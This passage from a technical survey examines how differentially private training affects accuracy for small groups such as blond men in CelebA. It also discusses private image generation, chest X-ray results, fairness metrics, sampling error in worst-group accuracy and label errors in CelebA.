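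Because the pooled figure is an average, it can hide differences between cells. In the film example, a pooled error rate of 70% covers genres with rates from 50% to 80%, and the spread could be much wider. A classifier that was always right on half the pool and always wrong on the other half would have the same 50% accuracy as one that tossed a coin for every image. Larger cells also count for more, since a cell with 39 test images has 39 times the weight of a cell with one.

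The pooled result therefore cannot show which people the model fails. It also cannot show whether privacy harmed most of the small cells or severely harmed a few. To find out, researchers would have to look for patterns within the pool, for example by comparing all the images with hats to all those without.

### A different set of attributes

Sanyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 11 attributes, Set B: arched eyebrows, bags under the eyes, blond hair, double chin, high cheekbones, pale skin, rosy cheeks, straight hair, necklace, necktie and young. Set B divides the test images into cells very similar in size to those from Set A. Private training greatly increased the accuracy discrepancy for the small cells from Set A but did no comparable harm to those from Set B.

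Cell size alone cannot explain this difference. One possible reason is that Set A includes lipstick and heavy makeup, which are strong cues to gender in CelebA. Rare combinations from Set A may therefore contain more people with conflicting cues, such as a woman with a receding hairline and no makeup. Their images would lie close to the decision boundary, where noise does the most harm. However, Set B also contains cues to gender, including neckties and necklaces, and the experiment did not test this explanation.

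### Attribute frequency in private image generation

Archbold and colleagues used private image generation to look for a link between frequency and harm across all of CelebA's attributes. They did the same for FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs labelled with seven racial groups, two genders and nine age ranges.

Their generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images that match given labels. They used DP-SGD to fine-tune only the layers that connect the labels to the image, then generated a synthetic training set with the same labels as the original one. They trained an ordinary, non-private classifier on the synthetic images and tested it on real photographs. For each attribute, they measured the relative fall in AUC compared with a classifier trained on images from a non-private generator.

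The table shows how an attribute's frequency relates to this loss. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and a value of −1 would mean that a rarer attribute always had a greater loss. The p-values include a correction for multiple tests.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Overall AUC | Spearman correlation | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 10 | 0.789 | −0.17 | 0.56 |
| CelebA | 1 | 0.548 | −0.06 | 0.72 |
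| FairFace | 10 | 0.595 | −0.67 | 0.006 |
| FairFace | 1 | 0.514 | −0.14 | 0.58 |

Frequency was almost unrelated to the loss in CelebA, but strongly related to it in FairFace at $\varepsilon=10$. A moderate link in CelebA is still possible, because a measured correlation of −0.17 across 40 attributes is compatible with a true value between about −0.46 and 0.15.

The results at $\varepsilon=1$ are less informative because the AUC on both datasets was close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. When a classifier is near chance on every attribute, the amount of AUC lost on each one depends mainly on how well the non-private version did. This resembles the equality through poor accuracy that Sanyal and colleagues describe.

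Some attributes also went against the expected pattern. Smiling lost a lot of AUC although it is common in CelebA. In FairFace, people aged 20 to 29 and Latino or Hispanic people each make up more than 15% of the images, yet both categories lost more than 20%. Archbold and colleagues suggest that attributes visible only in a small part of the face, such as a smile or eyeglasses, may be more vulnerable to noise. They did not test this, and their images were only 64 pixels wide, which could also make small details harder to preserve.

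### How generation differs from private classification

In private classification, DP-SGD trains the classifier directly. A misclassified image of a blond man produces a large gradient, and clipping shrinks it. A diffusion model instead learns to remove noise from whole images, so the size of its gradients depends on how hard each image is to reconstruct. An image of a blond man does not necessarily produce a larger gradient than other images do.

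Private generation also adds a second stage at which information can be lost, because the classifier can learn an attribute only if it appears clearly enough in the synthetic images. That classifier trains without clipping or noise, and Archbold and colleagues gave extra weight to rare attributes when training it. This used no additional privacy budget, because the generator's guarantee already covers the synthetic images. The extra weight may have weakened the link between frequency and harm.

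The two tests also use different measures. The AUC for eyeglasses measures how well a classifier detects eyeglasses, whereas the earlier test by Esipova and colleagues measured how accurately a model predicted the gender of people who wear them. Archbold and colleagues' results therefore concern rare classes and include no score for a combination such as blond men.

Hassanpour and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they trained a private classifier directly on CelebA's attributes. They grouped the attributes by how unevenly they divide between men and women. Average precision, another measure of how well a model ranks images, fell by 9.0 points for the most uneven attributes and 7.4 points for the others. Baldness, which is rare and almost exclusively male in CelebA, was among the attributes that lost most. These figures probably understate the loss caused by privacy, because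 the private model used several techniques to improve accuracy that the non-private baseline did not. The larger drop for the most uneven attributes suggests that imbalance matters, but most of the loss occurred regardless of it.

### Group size as a predictor of harm

Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 20 studies of unfairness in private learning and called the role of group imbalance "contested". They cite the smile-detection study by Farrand and colleagues, in which the accuracy gap grew markedly only when one group outnumbered the other by 999 to one. They also cite a test by Esipova and colleagues, in which DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap even on census data with equal numbers of men and women (14,000 each).

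Yao and Juarez conclude that two other conditions are probably necessary for privacy to increase unfairness: a small training set overall, and a difference between groups in their distance from the decision boundary. They add that the two are likely sufficient together. This does not follow from their argument, since conditions can each be necessary without being jointly sufficient.

Their emphasis on the size of the whole dataset seems to conflict with Sanyal and colleagues' theorems, in which more data never helps. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) proves that the unfairness due to privacy shrinks at the rate

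$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{n}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of model parameters and $n$ the number of training examples. The two results make different assumptions about growth. This bound is for a fixed set of groups, so each group gains examples as the dataset grows. In Sanyal and colleagues' distribution, new rare subpopulations appear as fast as new data, so each one stays as small as before.

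The four groups fit the first description better. Doubling CelebA would roughly double the number of blond men, whereas many of the new images would have attribute combinations not already in the dataset. The bound also compares the private model only with the best non-private one, which may itself be unfair to blond men.

Newer theory includes features that images share. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models each image as a clear signal common to its class plus a pattern that varies from image to image. The network can classify typical images from the signal, but it must memorise some of the patterns to classify unusual ones. Clipping slows this memorisation and noise disrupts it, so a small network trained with DP-SGD has a higher error on unusual images than overall. Experiments on artificial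 data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 supported the prediction. The unusual images in this model need not belong to a small labelled group.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes unequal harm to a group's share of the data, the strength of its features, and the effect of clipping on its gradients. A larger share reduces the error that privacy adds, but a small group with clear features could still be harmed less than a larger one with faint features. A prediction for blond men should therefore account for how visible their hair colour is in the photographs, as well as the size of the group.

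## Whether privacy or lower accuracy causes the gap

A private model is usually less accurate overall than a standard one, and less accurate models often do worst on small or difficult groups even when trained without privacy. So when private training widens the accuracy gap between groups, the cause could be privacy itself or simply the lower accuracy. Berrada and colleagues favour the second explanation. They treat the conflict between privacy and fairness as one between privacy and accuracy, and expect more accurate private models to have smaller gaps.

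### Choosing the baseline

Testing this idea takes two non-private models. One is the most accurate model that developers can train. The other is deliberately weaker, for example because its training stopped early, so that its overall accuracy matches the private model's. The privacy cost for group $g$ then splits into two parts:

$$c_g=\underbrace{\mathrm{Acc}_g^{\text{best}}-\mathrm{Acc}_g^{\text{matched}}}_{\text{lower accuracy}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Acc}_g^{\text{matched}}-\mathrm{Acc}_g^{\text{private}}}_{\text{different distribution of errors}}$$

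The total is the accuracy a group loses when a developer adopts private training, so it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to adopt it. The second part shows whether the private model spreads its errors differently from an ordinary model with the same number of errors. If that part is close to zero for every group, better private training should close the gap without special attention to groups.

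Two CelebA models can have nearly equal overall accuracy but very different accuracy on blond men, because blond men make up a small share of the test set. The second part must average to zero over all the test images, so a loss for one group requires gains elsewhere. A 13-point loss for blond men requires an average gain of only 0.12 points among everyone else. With ten classes of equal size, a 13-point loss for one class would require the other nine to gain an average of 1.4 points.

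The matched model can also be made in more than one way. Stopping training early, using a smaller network and removing training data can all lower overall accuracy by the same amount, but they may affect different groups.

### Chest X-rays

Berrada and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained network on two chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. At $\varepsilon=8$, the private model's AUC on CheXpert was 89.2%, compared with 90.0% without privacy. On MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 79.5% and 81.1%. Because these overall losses are small, the choice between the two baselines makes little difference.

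Each group's gap was the overall AUC minus the group's AUC, averaged over 20 training runs. The private and non-private models had similar gaps across age, sex and race. The average difference between them was close to zero for groups of all sizes, although it varied more among small groups. On MIMIC-CXR, the non-private models had larger maximum gaps by age and insurance type, and the private models had larger maximum gaps by race and sex.

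Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*, reached a similar conclusion with 193,311 X-rays from a German hospital. The losses below are the differences in AUC between their private and non-private models.

| Patients | Training images | Non-private AUC | Points lost at $\varepsilon=7.89$ | Points lost at $\varepsilon=0.29$ |
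|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 100,659 | 89.5% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Women | 52,843 | 90.1% | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6% | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 91.0% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 89.7% | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 88.7% | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2% | 2.7 | 6.9 |

Patients under 30 were by far the smallest group, yet their performance fell the least. It fell the most for the oldest patients, for whom the non-private model already performed worst. Difficulty seems to matter more than group size here, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also found signs that private training reduced performance more on difficult diagnoses. The gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from 3.5 points with the non-private model to 4.2 at $\varepsilon=7.89$ and 5.2 at $\varepsilon=0.29$.

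These results do not carry over directly to blond men. Each age or sex group contains both healthy and sick patients, whereas each of the four CelebA groups contains only one hair-colour class. AUC also would not change if a private model ranked people as well as a non-private one but labelled fewer of them blond.

### Equal accuracy on CIFAR-10

Berrada and colleagues compared private and non-private models of equal accuracy on CIFAR-10, treating each class as a group. They did not test CelebA. Their best non-private model was 93% accurate, and their private model, at $\varepsilon=8$, was 81% accurate. The private model did much worse than the 93% model on some classes, but its accuracy on the worst class, cats, was similar to that of a non-private model that they stopped training at about 80% accuracy. Throughout training, the private models recognised cats at least as well as non-private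 models of the same overall accuracy.

This supports the view that lower accuracy causes the gap, at least when classes are balanced. The result also depends on averaging the model's parameters over recent training steps. Without averaging, the private models' class accuracies varied so much between runs that it was unclear which class was worst. Some runs labelled too few images "cat" and too many "dog", and others did the reverse. A single private run can therefore show a disparity that another run would not. Non-private models of the same accuracy varied much less.

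The order of class difficulty also changed with epsilon in private models, where deer were harder to classify than dogs at small epsilons and easier at large ones. In non-private training, the order stayed the same as the model improved.

The private model no longer matched a non-private model of equal overall accuracy when one class became very rare. Berrada and colleagues removed some of the cat images from training but kept the test set balanced. With a half or a quarter of the cat images left, the private model still recognised cats about as well as the non-private one. With 10% left, it never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was about 75%.

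They repeated this with cars, an easy class. At 10%, non-private models with the same overall accuracy recognised far more cars than the private model. Lower accuracy alone therefore cannot explain the disparity under extreme imbalance. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (2025) likewise warns that privacy can worsen the problem of rare classes.

The reduced cat class had about 500 images, or 1.1% of the training set, which is close to the 0.85% for blond men. But no other images had the cat label, while blond men share the blond label with 22,880 images of blond women. A private model can learn much of what blond hair looks like from the women, so it may not fail on blond men as completely as on cats.

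### Equal accuracy on the four groups

Kulynych and colleagues published group accuracies that allow a rough test of the same idea on CelebA. Multiplying these accuracies by the official test counts gives the number of images each model classified correctly.

| | Test images | Standard training | DP-SGD | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 9,474 | 9,572 | +98 |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 7,535 | 7,535 | 0 |
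| Blond women | 2,480 | 1,984 | 1,835 | −149 |
| Blond men | 180 | 76 | 52 | −24 |
| Everyone | 19,962 | 19,069 | 18,994 | −75 |
| Overall accuracy | | 95.5% | 95.2% | −0.4 points |

The two models are almost equally accurate overall, but accuracy on blond men is 42% for the non-private model and 29% for the private one. Taken at face value, this is evidence that lower overall accuracy does not cause the gap. The private model makes more errors on blond people and fewer on non-blond women.

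Much of this could come from the private model being less likely to label anyone "blond". It gives that label to about 270 fewer people. If the scores of blond women and blond men follow bell curves of equal width, and private training only raises the threshold, then a rise that lowers accuracy on blond women from 80% to 74% would lower it on blond men from 42% to about 34%. That would account for more than half of the men's 13-point loss and leave about ten photographs unexplained.

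If the model relied more on gender, it would also tend to label more non-blond women blond, but it labelled fewer. Researchers could test the threshold explanation by adjusting both models to label the same number of people blond and then comparing the groups again.

Because the published accuracies are whole percentages, the private model's true overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.4 points higher to 1.2 points lower than the standard model's. The loss for blond men is about 23 of 180 photographs. If the two results were independent, sampling error alone would allow a true loss of between about 3 and 23 points.

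Kulynych and colleagues did not tune their private and standard models, and the models' nearly equal accuracy was a coincidence. The standard model had fitted almost every training image, unlike the early-stopped model in the CIFAR-10 test. Non-private models with similar overall accuracy can do as badly as the private one on the worst group. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments, standard models with average accuracies of 94.8%, 95.8% and 94.6% scored 41.1%, 37.8% and 25.0% on the worst group. This 16-point spread is larger than the 13-point difference between Kulynych and colleagues' two models, so changing ordinary training settings could produce a difference that large.

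### A second test on the four groups

In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022) trained private and non-private models on the same four groups. They fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 and averaged the results over three runs. The gap is the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's.

| Epsilon | Standard objective: overall accuracy | Standard objective: gap | Group DRO: overall accuracy | Group DRO: gap |
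|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No privacy | 95.4% | 55.6 points | 95.3% | 51.4 points |
| 9.50 | 94.3% | 74.6 points | 89.9% | 3.9 points |
| 5.17 | 94.0% | 73.4 points | 89.1% | 8.0 points |
| 0.99 | 93.2% | 77.0 points | 87.3% | 5.6 points |

With the standard objective, the first private model lost 1.1 points of overall accuracy, while the gap grew by 19 points. A gap of 74.6 points means the worst group's accuracy was at most 25.4%. The gap varied by about three points or less between runs, so chance differences in training are unlikely to explain the increase.

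Tightening epsilon from 9.50 to 0.99 lowered overall accuracy by another 1.1 points but widened the gap by only 2.4 points. If lower accuracy were driving the gap, two equal losses of accuracy should have had more similar effects. Most of the widening came with the switch to private training, even at a loose epsilon. That switch adds clipping as well as noise, and it may also change which training settings work best.

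Under group DRO, private training lowered overall accuracy much more and nearly eliminated the gap. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to privacy acting as regularisation, and Kulynych and colleagues explain their importance-sampling results similarly. Without privacy or strong weight decay, group DRO hardly narrowed the gap. When overall accuracy falls, the gap can therefore be much larger or much smaller, depending on the training objective.

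### Smile detection with fewer men

In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) trained smile detectors on 30,000 CelebA images, half of them showing smiles, and varied the proportion of men from 30% down to 0.1%. They report that with a 70/30 mix of women and men, private training increased the disparity between the genders by 5.1 points at $\varepsilon=16.2$ and by 5.2 points at $\varepsilon=4.98$. They conclude that privacy can have unequal effects even when the imbalance is mild and the privacy guarantee is loose.

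Accuracy also fell, so this comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations. With a 90/10 mix, overall accuracy was 91.7% without privacy, 87.5% at $\varepsilon=16.2$, 85.6% at $\varepsilon=4.98$ and 71.1% at $\varepsilon=1.15$. But the least accurate model, at $\varepsilon=1.15$, did not have the largest gap. Except at the most extreme imbalance, its gap was the closest to the non-private one. Farrand and colleagues suggest that strict privacy obscured the training signal from everyone, so the classifier was poor for both genders.

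Farrand and colleagues also tracked accuracy for each gender during training on the 70/30 mix. The gap between genders stayed roughly constant as the non-private model improved, but kept growing in the private model. If low accuracy alone caused the gap, the non-private model should have had a larger gap early in training, when it was less accurate. This is some evidence that private training itself contributes to the gap, although they did not compare the models at matched accuracy.

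Farrand and colleagues' private models may have been weaker than necessary because they were trained with batches of 32 images. Berrada and colleagues used batches of 4,096 for their private X-ray models and found that very large batches significantly improved private training.

The most extreme result is hard to interpret. With only 30 men in the training data, the reported disparity at $\varepsilon=4.98$ was 52 points. That requires an accuracy below 48% on men, which is worse than random guessing. One possible reason is that the test data contained very few men.

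### How the measure changes the verdict

Demelius and colleagues found that privacy can affect groups unequally on one performance measure without doing so on another. The disagreement between measures can be large, as it is for Kulynych and colleagues' two models. The figures below come from the same group accuracies and test counts as before.

| Measure | Standard training | DP-SGD | Apparent effect of privacy |
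|---|---:|---:|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 42% | 29% | Harmful |
| Equal opportunity: accuracy on blond women minus blond men | 38 points | 45 points | Harmful |
| Accuracy parity: accuracy on men minus women | 5.1 points | 5.2 points | Almost none |
| Demographic parity: share of women labelled blond minus share of men | 17.6 points | 15.9 points | Beneficial |

The gap in demographic parity shrinks because the private model labels fewer people blond, and most of the people it labels blond are women. The private model correctly labels nearly a third fewer blond men, but accuracy parity barely changes because so few of the men are blond.

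Farrand and colleagues also found that the fairness measures could give conflicting results. At the most extreme gender imbalance, their strictest privacy setting did comparatively well on demographic parity but badly on equal opportunity.

### Tuning both models

Comparing a private model with the best non-private model is fair only if the private model is also the best available. Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, object that earlier studies usually applied DP-SGD to a network suited to ordinary training. This puts the private model at a disadvantage and can make privacy seem more harmful to some groups than it needs to be.

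The researchers searched a wide range of network designs and training settings separately for private and non-private models, using five tabular datasets about income, employment, law school and criminal records. They chose the models for overall performance, without trying to equalise the groups. With private training, gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity typically shrank or stayed negligible. However, the models received sex and race as tabular inputs, so the result may not hold for a face classifier that infers gender from photographs.

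Demelius and colleagues found that tuning did not reliably remove the unequal effect in their tests, which included CelebA's eyeglasses groups. They also found that DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which scales gradients to preserve their direction, may be sensitive to its settings, so its advantage in Esipova and colleagues' eyeglasses test might shrink under other settings.

Each tuning trial on the private data can reveal something about it, and the epsilon of the final training run does not cover the other trials. A developer can try hundreds of settings for a non-private model without this concern. Comparing the best of many private runs with the best of many non-private runs therefore makes the private method look better than it is, unless its epsilon covers all the trials.

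For blond hair, Kulynych and colleagues reported a tuned worst-group accuracy of 73.0% for standard training but none for plain DP-SGD. Privacy could lower accuracy for blond men by much more than 13 points if plain DP-SGD stayed near 29% after tuning, or by less if tuning helped it more than it helped standard training.

### A mathematical limit on the effect of privacy

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues approach the question through theory in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*. They compare a private model with the best non-private model of the same type, and show that if the two have similar parameters, no group's accuracy can differ much between them. For parameters $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ and any group $g$,

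$$\left|\mathrm{Acc}_g(\theta)-\mathrm{Acc}_g(\theta^*)\right|\;\le\;\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{L_x}{|\rho(x)|}\,\middle|\,g\right]\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert .$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the margin, the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. $L_x$ is the most that the margin can change when the parameters move by one unit. A prediction can switch between right and wrong only if the parameters move far enough to change the sign of its margin. The bound is therefore looser for a group with many images near the decision boundary, which agrees with Tran and colleagues' analysis of noise.

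The distance between the private and non-private models' parameters limits both the loss of overall accuracy and the change in each group's accuracy. Both must disappear as more data or a larger epsilon brings the private model closer to the non-private one. This fits Berrada and colleagues' expectation that accurate private models need not have larger gaps, but it does not show that models with equal accuracy have equal gaps, because two models can be equally accurate with very different parameters.

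Mangold and colleagues calculated the bound for CelebA with 182,339 training records and $\varepsilon=1$. With 99% probability, privacy changes their equal-opportunity measure by at most 10.4 points and overall accuracy by at most 4.9 points. For a US census dataset with about 1.5 million training records, the limits are 0.17 and 0.13 points. They also trained 100 private models at each setting and measured changes smaller than the bound.

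The CelebA test used a logistic regression that predicted one label from the other annotated attributes, excluding gender, rather than from photographs. Mangold and colleagues made the model private by adding noise once to the trained parameters, whereas DP-SGD adds noise at every training step. The 10.4-point limit is an average over the two genders, so the limit for one gender could be higher.

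Mangold and colleagues' calculation requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single best set of parameters. Deep networks don't have one, and two training runs can end with very different parameters even without privacy. The inequality would still hold for two deep networks whose margins change smoothly with their parameters, but it is useful only with a tight limit on the distance between those parameters. Mangold and colleagues leave finding such a limit to future work.

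## How far the score can be trusted

On CelebA's official split, worst-group accuracy usually comes from 180 test photographs of blond men, so each photograph is worth 0.56 percentage points. If those photographs were a random sample of $n$ from a larger population of similar ones, a measured accuracy $a$ would have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

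For the 180 blond men in the test set, the standard error at 85% accuracy is 2.7 points, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 5 points either way. That margin is about 7 points at 50% accuracy and 3 points at 95% accuracy. For the 9,767 non-blond women, it is only 0.4 points at 95% accuracy.

The real margin for blond men is probably wider, because their photographs are not independent. A model that gets an actor's hair colour wrong in one photograph is likely to get it wrong in others. If the 180 photographs showed 36 men, five times each, and results on two photographs of the same man had a correlation of 0.3, the sample would be worth only about 82 independent photographs, and the margin at 85% would be 7.7 points. In addition, the same photograph often appears several times in CelebA with slightly different cropping, compression or contrast, according to *Comparing Human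 and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021).

Researchers could narrow the margin by testing on more of the dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues count 1,749 images of blond men across the three splits. Cross-validation would use all of them for testing, by training several models on different parts of CelebA and testing each one on the people left out of its training. If the images were independent, this would reduce the margin at 85% accuracy to about 1.7 points. Cross-validation would also multiply the computation needed for training, and the scores would no longer be comparable with published ones.

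### Variation between training runs

Many papers train each model three or five times and report how much the scores vary. Each run starts from different random values, but all of them use the same test photographs. If three runs got 152, 153 and 154 blond men right, their standard deviation would be 0.6 points, although a different set of 180 photographs could have moved all three scores by 5 points. For an average over $R$ runs, the variance is roughly

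$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{R}+\sigma^2_{\text{images}},$$

and more runs reduce only the first term.

Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for group DRO, with a margin of 2.3 points. That margin reflects the number of test images, but it is one standard error, so the 95% margin is twice as wide.

### Comparing models on the same images

A difference between two models can be more certain than either score, because both models face the same easy and hard photographs. Let $b$ be the number of photographs that only model A gets right, and $c$ the number that only model B gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

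$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Suppose model A classifies 153 blond men correctly and model B classifies 144, a difference of 5 points. If the models had been tested on separate samples, the margin on the difference would be 7.8 points, and A's lead could easily be due to chance. On the same photographs, if only A is right on 12 and only B is right on 3 ($b=12$, $c=3$), the margin is 4.2 points, so A is probably better. With $b=27$ and $c=18$, the margin is 7.3 points and the result is again inconclusive.

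A table of accuracies does not contain $b$ and $c$, so readers can do this calculation only if researchers publish the individual predictions. It could narrow the range for the 13-point loss that Kulynych and colleagues measured under DP-SGD. Treating the two results as independent gave a range of about 3 to 23 points, but the range would be about 8 to 18 if the standard model also recognised every blond man that the private model did.

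### Why the minimum tends to be too low

The lowest of several noisy accuracies tends to come from a group that had bad luck, so on average it understates the true worst-group accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on both blond men and blond women, and higher on everyone else. The lower of the two measured accuracies would average about 89.1%. CelebA\* has four groups of 100 test images each. If the true accuracy were 90% on all four, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 86.9%.

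The bias is negligible for a standard model that scores 45% on blond men and 85% on the next group, because blond men almost always score lowest. It mainly affects models that perform about equally well on several groups, so worst-group accuracy slightly understates the benefit of methods that bring the groups to similarly high accuracy.

### Choosing a model on 182 photographs

Choosing settings by accuracy on the 182 validation images of blond men adds another source of chance error. Suppose one version of a model has a true accuracy of 85% on blond men and another has 82%. If their validation errors were independent, the worse version would score higher about 22% of the time. The errors of similar models usually overlap, which makes such a reversal less likely.

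Trying many settings also makes the winning validation score too high. If 16 settings all had a true accuracy of 85% and independent errors, the best validation score would average nearly 90%. The test score would not have this bias, since the test images were not used to choose the setting.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) try 16 random settings for each method, keep the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, and train it three times. The three runs measure how much training varies at the chosen setting, but not whether a different set of 182 validation photographs could have led to a different choice.

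The problem is much worse with less data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) cut the hair-colour test to 800 training and 200 validation images, to imitate medical projects with little data. In one version, blond men had eight training images and two validation images. Getting one of those two validation images right or wrong changed the validation average over the four groups by 12.5 points. They call model selection under these conditions "inherently unreliable".

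Their test set was much larger, at 20,260 images, but only 165 showed blond men. The table converts some of their scores into numbers of photographs.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Blond men correct, of 165 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 40.6% | 67 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 41.8% | 69 |
| Group DRO | 43.0% | 71 |
| Penalty on sensitivity to gender (RR-ClArC) | 66.1% | 109 |
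| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | 67.9% | 112 |

CFKD alters photographs so that the model's answer changes. A teacher then checks whether the hair colour really changed. If it did not, CFKD adds the altered photograph to the training set with its original label. CFKD led RR-ClArC by three photographs, well within sampling error, but both were clearly ahead of group DRO. CFKD also had an advantage, because the teacher standing in for a human expert was a model trained on balanced data.

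Delzer and Bender also tried to recover the gender groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the model. On the hair-colour data, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender, and none were accurate enough to use.

### How accurate the labels are

Many of CelebA's labels are wrong, which makes the score less reliable even apart from sampling error. Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand (2022), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, estimate that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. Each image has 40 labels, so an average error rate of 1% would be enough to produce this if the errors were independent. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how often any particular attribute is mislabelled.

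*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) gives a lower figure for images with label errors: 15%, or about 30,000. Its method flags labels that disagree with the predictions of a model trained on other images. Many of the errors it found were in the "No_Beard" label.

The most detailed audit is by Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. They made three checks:

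1. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random images for all 40 attributes.
2. The researchers found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, using face recognition and then inspection by eye, and compared CelebA's own labels within each pair.
3. For the 12 attributes on which the two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, two people agreed on the correct label for at least 500 images with each original value.

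| | Blond_Hair | Male |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annotators disagreed, of 1,000 images | 101 | 23 |
| CelebA's labels differed, of 5,068 duplicate pairs | 112 | 12 |
| Error rate among "yes" labels | Not estimated | 4.2% |
| Error rate among "no" labels | Not estimated | 0.2% |

Blond hair missed the 95% cut-off, so there is no error rate for it, but the duplicates give some idea of how often its labels are wrong. Of the 1,606 duplicate images labelled blond, 112 (7%) have a copy labelled not blond. At least one label in each such pair is wrong, unless editing changed how the hair looked or the colour was borderline. This check misses pairs in which both copies have the same wrong label.

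*MAAD-Face* (2020) reports a smaller check, in which three evaluators judged 50 positive and 50 negative images for each label. They disagreed with three of the "blond" labels and three of the "not blond" labels. With so few images, a measured error rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. The evaluators found no errors in the gender labels, but if the true error rate were the 4.2% that Wu and colleagues found among "male" labels, a sample of 50 would still contain no errors about one time in eight.

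Many disputed images are probably hard to classify rather than plainly mislabelled. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) used a hair-colour classifier's output scores to select 3,839 training images, many of them ambiguous. A model that processes images and text disagreed with the hair label on 1,679 of them (44%). A random sample of these disputed images included both clear errors and people whose hair colour was debatable. The 44% rate applies only to the selected images, but it suggests that label errors and difficult photographs tend to occur together.

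### What wrong labels do to the score

Wrong hair labels lower the score, and wrong gender labels can raise it. If a man with brown hair is labelled "blond", a classifier that correctly answers "not blond" is marked wrong. If a blond woman is labelled "male", she counts as a blond man and raises that group's accuracy because she is easy to classify.

The table shows what would happen if either error affected some of the 180 images, assuming the classifier is always right about the mislabelled people's hair.

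| True accuracy on blond men | Score if 11 of the 180 are not blond | Score if 18 of the 180 are women |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 37.6% | 46.0% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 93.9% | 100% |

At the 6% error rate in *MAAD-Face*, about 11 of the 180 images would have the wrong hair label. A perfect classifier would then score only 93.9%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes. Group DRO's published score of 88.9% means it matched the labels on 160 images, so at most about 20 hair labels are wrong, unless the model shared the annotators' mistakes.

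The gender errors could be more serious, because women are blond far more often than men. At an error rate of 4.2%, about 324 of the 7,715 test images labelled male would show women. If those women were blond as often as other women in the test set, they would account for about 65 of the 180 images labelled as blond men.

That figure is probably too high, because women whom annotators mistook for men may be blond less often than other women. The gender labels are also very consistent across duplicate images. If 4.2% of the labels were wrong at random, well over 100 duplicate pairs would have different gender labels, but only 12 do. The errors may come from faces that look ambiguous in every copy, or from auditors judging faces differently from the original annotators. None of these audits gives an error rate for blond men, although someone could check all 362 of the group's validation and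 test images by hand.

Correcting only the test labels would create another problem, because the model would still be trained on the original ones. Wu and colleagues corrected the label for a slightly open mouth throughout CelebA, partly by hand and partly with classifiers. One system trained on the original labels scored 94.2% when tested on the original labels but 85.2% on the corrected ones, evidently because it had learned the original annotators' idea of an open mouth. When both training and test labels were corrected, it scored 95.2%.

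### Wrong labels during training

Methods that balance the groups also depend on gender labels during training. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse what happens when a fraction $p$ of these labels is wrong at random. In their model, two small groups each make up a share $\pi$ of the data, and two large groups each make up $\tfrac12-\pi$. The apparent share of a small group becomes

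$$\pi^{(p)}=(1-p)\,\pi+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right).$$

With $\pi=2\%$ and $p=5\%$, each small group appears to be 4.3% of the data, because it includes mislabelled members of the large groups. Balancing the apparent groups then gives each true small group about 11% of the weight instead of 25%. The benefit of balancing shrinks as $p$ grows and disappears at $p=50\%$, when the labels carry no information.

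CelebA has only one very small group, blond men, but label errors would distort it in the same way. If 5% of the gender labels on blond people were wrong, about 1,144 blond women would join the 1,318 correctly labelled blond men, and women would make up 46% of the group labelled as blond men. Stromberg and colleagues report that on several datasets, their method did better than methods that rely on gender or similar labels once 5% of those labels were wrong. Their method infers small groups from the mistakes of a deliberately simple model.

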